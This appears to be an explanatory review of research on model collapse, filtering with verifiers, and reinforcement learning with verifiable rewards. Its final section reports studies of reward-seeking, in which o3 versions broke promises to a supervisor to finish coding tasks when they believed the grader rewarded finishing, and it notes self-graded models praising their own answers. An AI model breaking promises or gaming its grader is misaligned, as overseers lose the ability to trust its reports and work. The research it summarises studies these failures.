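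*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the result of a single chain of models matters more than the average across many chains, because developers cannot afford to train many chains of large models. By either measure, the decline is slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues find that the spread approaches zero after roughly *n* generations, where *n* is the number of samples in each generation.

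### How rare words disappear

Words can vanish in a similar way. If each model learns only how often each word occurs, a word missing from one generation's output gets a probability of zero in the next model and never comes back. Shumailov and colleagues show that a chain of such models eventually repeats a single word forever. The chance that a given word is the one left equals its share of the original text.

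Long before that, the chain loses its rare words. The table gives the chance that a word is still in use, calculated from a formula by Suresh and colleagues.

| Times the word appeared in the original text | Still in use after 10 generations | Still in use after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 86% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A word's risk of being lost when a model trains on an earlier model's output depends on how many times the word appears, and hardly at all on the size of the collection. A name that occurs ten times in a trillion words is about as vulnerable as one that occurs ten times in a million. A larger collection protects the words it repeats more often, but it also adds new rare ones. Small human groups can lose a remedy in the same way when only a few people know it and each learner has one teacher.

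Real language models do more than count words. They can give some probability to a phrase they have never seen, which may help them keep a rare word, but they can also fail to learn a fact that appears several times in their training data. The table is therefore a guide to what disappears first, not a forecast for any actual model.

### Errors that more data cannot fix

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. The first is sampling error, which causes all the losses described so far and would disappear with unlimited data. The second is a model too limited to represent the data. For example, if a group's heights have two separate peaks, a single bell curve will predict many people of in-between heights when there are few. The third is imperfect training, which can favour some patterns over others even when the data are unlimited and the model could represent them all.

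These errors can add to one another. In a simulation in *ForTIFAI* (2025), a bell curve eventually collapsed when the fitting was exact, and collapsed much sooner when it was noisy. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies four sources of error in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. It shows that one of these sources alone is enough to make each generation drift further from the real data.

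Finite samples introduce random errors, which move different chains in different directions. Chains of the same design also drift in a similar direction because they share the same model limits and imperfect training, much as chains of human learners do when they share a prior.

The way developers generate text can also make rare words rarer. Many use a setting called temperature, which makes a model favour probable words more strongly when it is below 1. Suppose a model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.8, it will use the rarer word only about 6% of the time. If each later model learns the previous model's output frequencies exactly and also writes at 0.8, the rarer word's share falls to about 1.3% after three generations and 0.1% after five. This decline happens even with unlimited data and perfect learning, and it is far faster than the losses from sampling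 in a large data set.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

In their 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model. They took OPT-125m, a small model released by Meta, and trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each block of 64 tokens and generated the next 64, producing an artificial data set as large as the original. They trained the next model on that data set and continued the chain for nine generations.

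The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text made it 20 to 28 points worse. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

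In another version of the experiment, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original articles, and the models got only slightly worse. So the paper that made collapse famous also contains evidence that a modest amount of real data prevents most of it, at least for a small model over nine generations.

Later models wrote less varied text, mostly passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also wrote some strange passages that it would almost never have produced. Repetition does not fully explain the decline, because the models did even worse when the researchers penalised it.

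It is hard to tell how much of the damage came from copying and how much from how the models generated text. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation rather than sampling continuations in proportion to their probability. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that text produced by beam search has a very different distribution of words from human text. Beam search probably made the data less varied in every generation, as sampling at a low temperature does.

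### Keeping the old data

Most early studies of collapse assumed that developers discard all earlier data and train each model only on its predecessor's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that new text on the internet is added to the old text instead of replacing it. They compared training on data that were replaced in each generation with training on data that accumulated.

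Researchers trained language models with between 9 million and 125 million weights on short stories for young children, starting each generation with a new, untrained model. Error on the original stories rose when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed the same or fell when generated stories were added to them. Larger data sets don't fully explain the difference. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the earlier stories with a set of generated ones that grew to the same size as the combined set, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment didn't test whether the original data has to come from humans.

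Keeping the old data also helped a diffusion model that generates the shapes of molecules, but it helped less with pictures of faces. The face models ended up producing a single kind of face when generated faces replaced the real ones. When the researchers kept the real faces, error still rose slowly, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses.

To explain the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed linear regression, in which a model predicts an outcome by giving each input a weight. For example, a model might predict house prices from ten facts about each house. The first model learns from real prices, and each later model learns from the previous model's predictions for the same houses, with random noise added.

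If there are *T* houses, *d* facts about each and noise with variance σ², the expected squared error of generation *k* is

- σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *k* if new prices replace the old ones;
- σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²) if new prices join the old ones.

The first expression grows without limit, while the sum in the second never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In generation *k*, the newest batch makes up only 1/*k* of the data, so its noise moves the weights by 1/*k* as much and adds 1/*k*² as much to the squared error.

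The table applies these formulas to 111 houses with ten facts each and a noise variance of 1. It also includes the control in which a growing synthetic set replaces the old data, and a model that gets a new batch of real houses and prices in every generation.

| Generation | New data replace old | Larger synthetic sets replace old | New data join old | Every batch is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
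| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 | 0.0009 |

By the hundredth generation, only 1% of the accumulated prices are real, yet error is only about 1.6 times what it was at the start. But the chain has learned nothing from the other 99%. A model trained on the same total number of prices, all of them real, would have about 180 times less error. Keeping the old data mostly preserves earlier gains but never adds to them. Prystawski and colleagues' limit for chains of ideal learners implies the same.

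In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse if old data are kept in the training set, even as the share of real data falls towards zero. But they also construct cases outside those assumptions in which models collapse arbitrarily fast even though the original data remain in the training set.

### Eight meanings of collapse

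Researchers have disagreed about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some define collapse by an increase in the model's error, which may be any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. Others concern the model's output, such as a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases or the appearance of things that never occur in real data. Under another definition, collapse means that additional data no longer reduce error at the expected rate.

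Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows collapse because they define the term differently. In one study, an image generator's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because error had stopped increasing.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be had it been trained on the same amount of natural data. By this definition, the regression chain that kept all its data had collapsed by the tenth generation, even though its error was bounded. This definition is the most useful for judging whether knowledge accumulates, because a chain can stop getting worse without improving.

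The definitions also matter for the bell curve. The spread vanishes whether the variance estimate divides by *n* − 1 or by *n*, but the choice can determine whether the average error grows without limit. Shumailov and colleagues proved that with the corrected estimate, which divides by *n* − 1, the expected squared distance between the original curve and the fitted one grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean, which takes a random step in each generation with nothing to pull it back, and not from the shrinking spread. With the usual estimate, which divides by *n*, the steps shrink fast enough that the mean's expected squared drift never exceeds the original variance.

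Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic collapse is unlikely in practice, because developers keep old data, add new data and improve their filtering over time. They also calculate that in the simple word-counting chain, the number of successive models it takes until only one outcome remains grows with the size of the data set multiplied by its variety. For a data set the size of the public web, it would take trillions of models.

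That calculation is reassuring only about total collapse. A rare word can vanish within a few generations if developers replace their data, however large the data set is. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare cases, though they cannot say how many or how fast. If developers keep the original text, the word stays in their data, but they may train on only a sample of that data, which could leave the word out. Experiments suggest that error also stabilises when developers train on a sample, although Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof.

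### When a small share of synthetic data does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Strong Model Collapse* that a model may stop improving as its training set grows, even if only 1% of the data are synthetic. This would be a problem for developers, who rely on more data to reduce error.

Their main proof also concerns linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. The synthetic data follow slightly different weights from the real data. For instance, they might put too high a value on a garden when predicting house prices. With unlimited data, the model learns an average of the two sets of weights, so some error remains. The remaining squared error is roughly

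*p*² × (the squared error of a model trained only on the synthetic data),

where *p* is the synthetic share. With *p* = 1%, it is one ten-thousandth of the error from purely synthetic data, and with *p* = 10% it is one hundredth. "Collapse" here means that improvement stops at some level, which may be very low. It does not mean that the model becomes useless.

The result also assumes that the mismatch between synthetic and real data stays the same as the amount of data grows. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data used for testing, so careless human writing would count too. If generators improve, the mismatch shrinks and so does the remaining error. The researchers also found that a mismatch can harm larger models more, although this may reverse when a model is very large relative to its data.

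Experiments with language models suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports a large study of a single round of training. Models did not get worse when they learned from a mixture of natural text and text that another model had rephrased. But adding textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch made them worse on other kinds of text, especially when there was little data. This is probably because rephrased text still takes its content from the human original. Because the study covered only one round, it doesn't show what would happen if models rephrased one another's work for many generations.

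No single share of synthetic data is likely to be safe for every model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that the safe share depends on the task. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the generated data remained stable over the generations when 90% of each training set was fresh real data.

### One real data point per round

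*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) found that a single outside data point can prevent collapse in simple models called exponential families, a class of probability distributions that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. *Physical Review Letters* published a later version, with a fourth author, in May 2026.

A simple example is a model that learns how often a coin lands heads. In each round, a new model learns from flips simulated by the previous one. Sooner or later, all the flips in one round come up the same, say heads. The next model then gives tails a probability of zero, and so does every later model. If each round also includes one flip of the real coin, tails can come back, so the models never get stuck permanently. Jangjoo and colleagues show that one real flip is enough however many simulated flips each round contains. The real flip has to be new in every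 round, because a flip added only once would soon lose its influence.

A model can avoid permanent collapse and still be inaccurate. According to the researchers' formula, the model's long-run estimates vary as much as if it had learned from about twice as many real data points as it receives in one round. If it receives one real flip of a fair coin per round, that is equivalent to learning from about two flips. In the long run, it is equally likely to put the chance of heads anywhere between 0% and 100%, even if it also sees a million simulated flips each round. Someone who ignored the simulated flips and kept one real flip from each round would typically be off by about 5 percentage points after 100 rounds, and would keep improving as more rounds passed. With 100 real flips per round, the model's long-run estimates would typically be off by about 3.5 points.

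If a language has 1,000 equally common words and each round includes one real word, the same formula predicts a large loss of variety. In the long run, two words drawn at random from the model's output would be the same about a third of the time, compared with 0.1% in the real language. A handful of words would usually dominate, although the chain would not be stuck forever on one.

Jangjoo and colleagues also show that a prior can sometimes prevent collapse without any outside data. The model's estimates then settle around the prior, as in chains of human learners, whether or not the prior is true. In one example, with counts of random events, only outside data prevented collapse.

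The researchers acknowledge that their proof relies on classical statistics, which assumes far fewer adjustable weights than large neural networks have. Yasser Roudi, one of the researchers, told Live Science that the next step is to test the principle on larger and more complex models (*How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*). Another theoretical analysis, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work had implied.

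### Does language decay as the cultural theory predicts?

The statistical theories predict that a chain will lose rare things, but they don't predict what will happen to the structure of language. In the experiments with miniature languages, those that people learned but never used to communicate became easier to learn and then too simple to be useful. If the same happens with language models, structure should first increase and then decline, unless something favours text that communicates well.

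Guo and colleagues tested this in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* with two models of about 7 billion weights each, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They began with 50,000 passages from a large public collection of text. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the next model on them. They started each fine-tuning from the original base model, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. They repeated each chain five times.

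Their measure of structure is a correlation between meaning and form, which is high when sentences with similar meanings usually have similar grammatical patterns. For example, "The nurse handed a cup to the patient" and "A boy threw a ball to his sister" describe similar kinds of events and have the same pattern. Human-written text scored about 0.43.

In some chains, the researchers removed 30% of the passages in each generation. They chose these passages either at random or using a larger model's scores for how useful each passage was for answering questions, summarising and drawing consistent conclusions. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2.

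| Treatment of the text | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Keep a random 70% | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Keep the most useful 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Keep everything, starting from very regular text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Structure rose and then fell, as the cultural theory predicts, and the same happened with Mistral. Random removal made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the choice of passages rather than the smaller amount of text. A separate test of whether models could interpret new combinations of familiar words showed a similar pattern.

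The fall is better evidence than the rise. The early rise might only mean that the models were cleaning up inconsistencies in the original text. To address this, the researchers started some chains from artificial text with completely regular grammar. Structure still rose, but only by 0.02, while the human-written collections typically differed from their average by about 0.04.

The models also lost more variety in rare expressions than in common ones, as the statistical theories would predict. The rarest quarter of sentence types kept only 32% of their original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions disappeared early, while plain statements survived. Irregular verbs became regular, starting with the less common ones, so "wrung" became "wringed". Children and adult learners make similar changes.

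Another of the study's measures does not support the conclusion that Guo and colleagues draw from it. In most texts, a word's frequency falls with its rank in proportion to 1/rank^α, a pattern known as Zipf's law. In the unfiltered LLaMA-2 chains, the exponent α fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which the researchers interpret as a narrowing of vocabulary. But a lower exponent means that common words make up a smaller share of the text. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the ten most common would make up about 37% of the text with an exponent of 1.07 and only 14% with 0.82.

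*Mirostat* (2020) shows that if word frequencies follow Zipf's law, lowering the temperature raises the exponent, and *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts* (2018) found higher exponents in text that an older type of language model wrote at low temperatures. Guo and colleagues report the opposite, with lower exponents at lower temperatures. It is unclear why, so the exponent is not good evidence that vocabulary shrank. Their count of distinct words is better evidence. It fell from 28,412 to 14,209 in the unfiltered chains and to 22,847 in those that kept the most useful text.

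The study has other limits. The researchers measured sentence structure only in English, with two models that were small by 2026 standards. The models generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which itself makes rare words less likely. At a temperature of 1, the structure score ended higher, at 0.37. Each generation also started from the same base model, which restored what that model had learned from human text. Models trained from scratch on one another's output might therefore decline faster. The study didn't measure whether the models' factual statements remained true.

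It is also uncertain whether selecting useful text stopped the decline or only slowed it. With that filter, structure peaked at 0.51 in the fifth generation and fell to 0.48 by the tenth. The filter also used a larger model, with 13 billion weights, to select text from a model with 7 billion, so it may have picked out good passages that the smaller model could not have identified by itself.

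## Models trained on output that has passed a check

When Guo and colleagues let a larger model choose which passages to keep, the text kept its structure much better than when they retained every passage or discarded some at random. Developers can filter far more strictly in subjects where a right answer is easy to recognise, such as mathematics and programming. They have a model attempt each problem in a set many times. A verifier checks every attempt, the developers train the model on those that pass, and the improved model produces the next batch of attempts.

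Reinforcement learning does much the same without first collecting a data set. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when the scores come from a fixed check, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running code against tests.

### How good the verifier has to be

Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are right and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 270 right answers pass. The quality of the training data then depends on how many of the 700 wrong answers also pass.

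| Wrong answers the verifier accepts | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 30% | 270 | 210 | 56% |
| 90% | 270 | 630 | 30% |

How much a verifier improves the data depends on the ratio between the rate at which it accepts right answers and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 90% of both leaves the proportion of right answers unchanged. One that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an answer is right by nine, for example from 3:7 to 27:7. A stricter verifier that accepts 9% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones would produce equally clean data, but the model would have to make ten times as many attempts to fill the same data set.

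Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out what a new model learns from data filtered in this way. Their theorem covers a simple case with two possible answers and unlimited data. If the verifier accepts a share φ of right answers and a share ψ of wrong ones, the new model learns the correct rule perfectly as long as the original error rate is below

*p*\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

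If the error rate is above *p*\*, the model learns the exact opposite of the correct rule. For the three verifiers in the table, *p*\* is 90%, 75% and 50%. The error rate is 70%, so the model would learn the correct rule with either of the two better verifiers and the opposite rule with the worst one. The error rate is below *p*\* exactly when more than half of the kept answers are right. With only two possible answers, right and wrong examples push the model toward opposite rules, and with enough data it learns the rule that most of the examples support.

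The theorem overstates how well a mediocre verifier works, because its result depends on how many wrong answers get through, regardless of any pattern in them. In simulations with limited data, Feng and colleagues found that a weak verifier gave the best results with about 10,000 selected examples and did worse with more. A likely reason is that the verifier kept letting through the same kinds of mistake, which a model learns more thoroughly from a larger data set.

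They also trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a grid of figures called a matrix stretches space. After 200,000 solved examples, about 20% of its answers were within 1% of the truth. For 60% of the matrices, at least one of the model's 50 most probable answers was that close. Its single most probable answer was that close for just 19%, so the model's own probabilities were a poor guide to which of its answers were good.

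The researchers then trained new models on up to 10 million of these generated answers. Without a check, the new models did worse than the one that had produced the data, even with 50 times as many examples as it had learned from. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. New models began to do slightly better than the old one even with a poor verifier, which accepted every right answer and roughly half of the wrong ones, so only about a third of the kept answers were right. The two-answer theorem would have predicted failure, because a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question only misleads a model. An eigenvalue that is off by 2% also counts as wrong, but it still teaches the model something.

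A stronger model is not always a better verifier. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarise news articles and tried several ways of choosing summaries for training. Keeping those that shared the most words with professional writers' summaries worked best. Training on the top eighth by this measure gave better results than training on the professionals' complete set. Llama-3, a newer model that wrote better summaries, chose no better than chance. Llama-2 did better when choosing from its own summaries, perhaps because it tended to pick examples that were easy to learn from.

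Llama-2 improved with the help of outside information, because it had read many more news articles than in its original training on this task. The other successful checks also brought in outside information. The perfect verifier for eigenvalues had access to the true values, and the best selector of summaries compared them with the professionals' versions. This agrees with the limit that Prystawski and colleagues proved for chains of learners. In the example with 1,000 attempts, each verdict from the best verifier supplies about 0.46 bits of information about whether the attempt is right, compared with about 0.24 bits from the middle verifier and none from the worst.

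### When the same mistakes keep getting through

One round with the middle verifier raises the share of right answers from 30% to 56%. Whether a second round helps depends on why the verifier accepted the remaining wrong answers. If it errs at random, each round triples the odds that an answer is right. If it always accepts the same kinds of mistake, only those mistakes remain after the first round, and a second round can't remove them.

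The table assumes that each new model is right as often as the data it learned from, and that the verifier keeps rejecting a random tenth of the right answers.

| Rounds of training | Verifier slips at random | Verifier always accepts the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 79% | 54% |
| 3 | 92% | 51% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 33% |

After ten rounds, the model in the last column has lost nearly everything it gained, although its verifier has the same accuracy on the original answers as the verifier in the column beside it. If this verifier also rejected the same right answers every time, the share would stay at 56%.

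Computer programs used as verifiers rarely make random errors. A set of software tests that never tries a negative number will accept a program that fails only on negative numbers every time. Developers who want to repeat the cycle of checking output and training on it therefore need to find out what their verifier misses and change the verifier between rounds, or use one that misses nothing.

### Games, invented tasks and program search

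The rules of a board game determine who has won, so a program can check every result without error. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind used this check in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), which introduced AlphaZero. The program started with the rules and random play, and never saw a human game. Given a position, its neural network estimated how promising each move was and who would win. Before each move, a search used these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the game's final result. As the network improved, so did the search, which produced better games for further training.

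AlphaZero learned chess entirely from the output of its own earlier versions. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games and lost six. Training a model on the output of its earlier versions therefore does not have to end in collapse.

But a program that plays only against itself is tested only on positions that arise in its own games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a leading Go program that had learned in a similar way, in more than 97% of games. The opponent was not especially good at Go, but it won by steering KataGo into a kind of blunder that had evidently seldom been exploited in its practice games.

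Programming comes closer than most subjects to having a game's clear test of success, because a computer can run the code. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one language model invent small programming tasks and solve them. In some tasks, the model had to predict what a short program would output, and running the program gave the right answer. The model received no reward for inventing a task that it always solved or never solved. For other tasks, the reward was higher the less often it succeeded. This kept the tasks near the limit of what the model could do.

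The researchers supplied no human-written problems at this stage, yet average scores on mathematics and coding tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. The models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, so these gains don't show that a language model could start from nothing, as AlphaZero did.

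Improvements can also accumulate outside a model's weights. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a collection of computer programs. A language model proposes changes to the promising ones, an automatic scorer runs the results, and the better programs join the collection. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needed 49. The collection preserved each gain without requiring the language model to change, much as the display of planes and their distances preserved gains for Caldwell and Millen's volunteers.

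### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians traditionally rely on one another to find mistakes in proofs, and a convincing mistake can survive for decades. A proof assistant such as Lean removes much of that risk. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in complete detail. A small core program, the kernel, checks every logical step and rejects a proof if any step does not follow. The check is fast, gives the same result every time and identifies the faulty step, so it has several features of a good test.

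The company Axiom Math completed the largest demonstration so far in October 2026. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes Axiom's computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines.

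The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 departures from the published record that needed more attention. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that they found a flaw in a published argument for it and used a different route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

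Human mathematicians had therefore kept a correct result for decades with a faulty argument for part of it. They may have been lucky, or the theorem's many connections to the rest of the subject may have protected it, since a false theorem would probably have led to contradictions elsewhere. A formal check does not depend on luck or on those connections.

Nobody could read all 43 million lines, and readers don't need to if they trust the kernel and confirm that the definitions and the final statement match what mathematicians mean. The kernel can't check that match. If someone defined prime numbers in a way that included 1, Lean would still accept correct proofs about the wrong thing. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, consider AI remarkably good at proving theorems, with or without a proof assistant, and are generally optimistic about its role.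 But they are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible, and think a poorly done effort would probably cause lasting damage.

Later learners can build on a checked theorem without repeating its proof or worrying about accumulated copying errors, which they can't do with ordinary model output. In November 2026, Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, both people and AI agents can import its theorems directly into new proofs. Knowledge can accumulate this way with almost perfect fidelity, but only if people can state it precisely enough for Lean to check.

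### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Keeping only successful attempts teaches a model nothing if none of its attempts succeed. This has led researchers to dispute whether training with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more of the problems at least once when given many attempts, often hundreds.

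An example with ten problems shows how both results can be true. Suppose the untrained model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. It will average 5% with one attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem it will almost certainly solve all ten. After training, the model solves eight of them 90% of the time and no longer produces the approaches that worked on the other two. It now averages 72% with one attempt, but never solves more than eight. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made good answers more likely without extending what the models could do. Distillation from a stronger model did extend what they could do.

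*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), an analysis of how models come to rely on too few strategies, derives an equation for this training in which each solution's probability changes in proportion to its current value. A solution that turns up once in a hundred attempts can quickly become common, but the probability of one that turns up once in a billion will hardly change, because the model almost never tries it and so earns no reward for it. The equation also includes the effect that training on one attempt has on others, so success with one method can make a related method more likely, even if the model has never tried it.

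Other researchers challenged the way Yue and colleagues counted successes. Many of the test problems have whole-number answers, which a model can reach through faulty reasoning. If each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of a lucky answer, a model that makes 256 attempts will get at least one about 72% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the trained models could stay ahead even with many attempts.

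The amount and variety of training also seem to matter. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains tended to be largest on tasks where the original model had been weakest. Yue and colleagues' finding therefore probably reflects short training on familiar problems more than the method's limits.

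Results from 2026 also make a strict limit implausible. The Lean proof of the classification included a new result in group theory, which no model could have copied from a textbook. But Axiom's agents had search, a detailed plan and human direction, so the proof doesn't show how much training on checked output contributed.

The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one also matters less when tasks have many steps. If a proof takes five steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 100,000 attempts. If training raises that rate to 90%, the model will complete the proof in about 59% of attempts. The model could already do each step occasionally, but it now regularly completes proofs that were practically out of reach, and the next round of training can start from them.

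Losing rarely used approaches is a more lasting problem. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups stopped improving because everyone soon followed the same line of discoveries. A model that keeps only the most successful approach could get stuck in the same way, even if its verifier never makes a mistake.

### Voting and self-grading

Most questions have no verifier like Lean, so developers look for substitutes. One is to ask the model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues tried this on mathematics in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). At first, the models improved about as much as models trained on the true answers. With further training, they began to give the same answer to every question, which the method always counted as correct, and their accuracy collapsed.

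The early improvement did not require any outside information. Suppose that a model's most common answer is right on 60 questions out of 100, and that it gives that answer half of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer in only 20% of attempts. Its average accuracy is 38%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%. Further voting can't raise accuracy, because the vote rewards the wrong answer on the other 40 questions. The model also no longer produces the right answers to those questions, so even a better verifier could not select them.

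Other models can provide a more independent check. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), small models checked one another's solutions. Removing this step lowered average accuracy from 54.8% to 37.8%.

A verifier with no standard produces something closer to random drift. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights on questions mostly about itself, and let it score each of its own answers from 0 to 9 with no criteria. The 60 runs used the same starting model and the same questions in the same order, but each ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings, some wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, and others praised their own answers as complete and worth full marks. Zhong calls it mostly a toy project, but the result differs from the chains of human learners that all settled on "longer means taller".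 When a model sets its own rewards, it can reinforce whatever it happened to do early on, so runs with the same prior can end up far apart.

### Learning to please the grader

Even a fairly good verifier may train a model to work out what the verifier will reward rather than to do what the developers want. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the verifier rewards what the developers want, so the difference appears only when it rewards something else.

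Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other read that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leaders preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

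| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because a capable model might disbelieve a statement in its instructions or recognise it as a test. The later version already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it was trained on any of the documents. Training it to believe that graders reward finishing the task therefore changed little, while training it to believe that they reward honesty changed its behaviour almost completely. This suggests that it already acted as though graders rewarded finishing the task.

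Later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters, such as whether to use double quotation marks in code, though the trend varied in strength across tasks. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and did not mention a grader, the models' preferences changed less over the run. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

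It is unclear how widely the finding applies. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to replicate it during a training course. The test used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. This may be because Olmo 3 had much less reinforcement learning than o3, or because its graders were harder to anticipate. One small replication isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it suggests that training with verifiable rewards doesn't always produce models that seek to please the grader.

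Training a model on several kinds of task may make it more likely to try to please the grader, although such training is the usual way to stop a model from learning a trick that works on only one kind. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as trying to please the grader.

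To see why, suppose that each rewarded step raises the odds of a habit by 1%, and that a developer can run 1,000 steps. If all of them take place in one setting, a habit that works only there is rewarded every time, and its odds rise about 21,000-fold. If the developer divides the steps equally among 100 settings, each specialised habit is rewarded only ten times, and its odds rise by about 10%. A habit that works in every setting is still rewarded 1,000 times, so its probability could rise from 1 in 10,000 to about two in three. *Physics of RL* has a more careful toy model, in which enough variety also makes reward-seeking dominate, even if it is very unlikely at the start.

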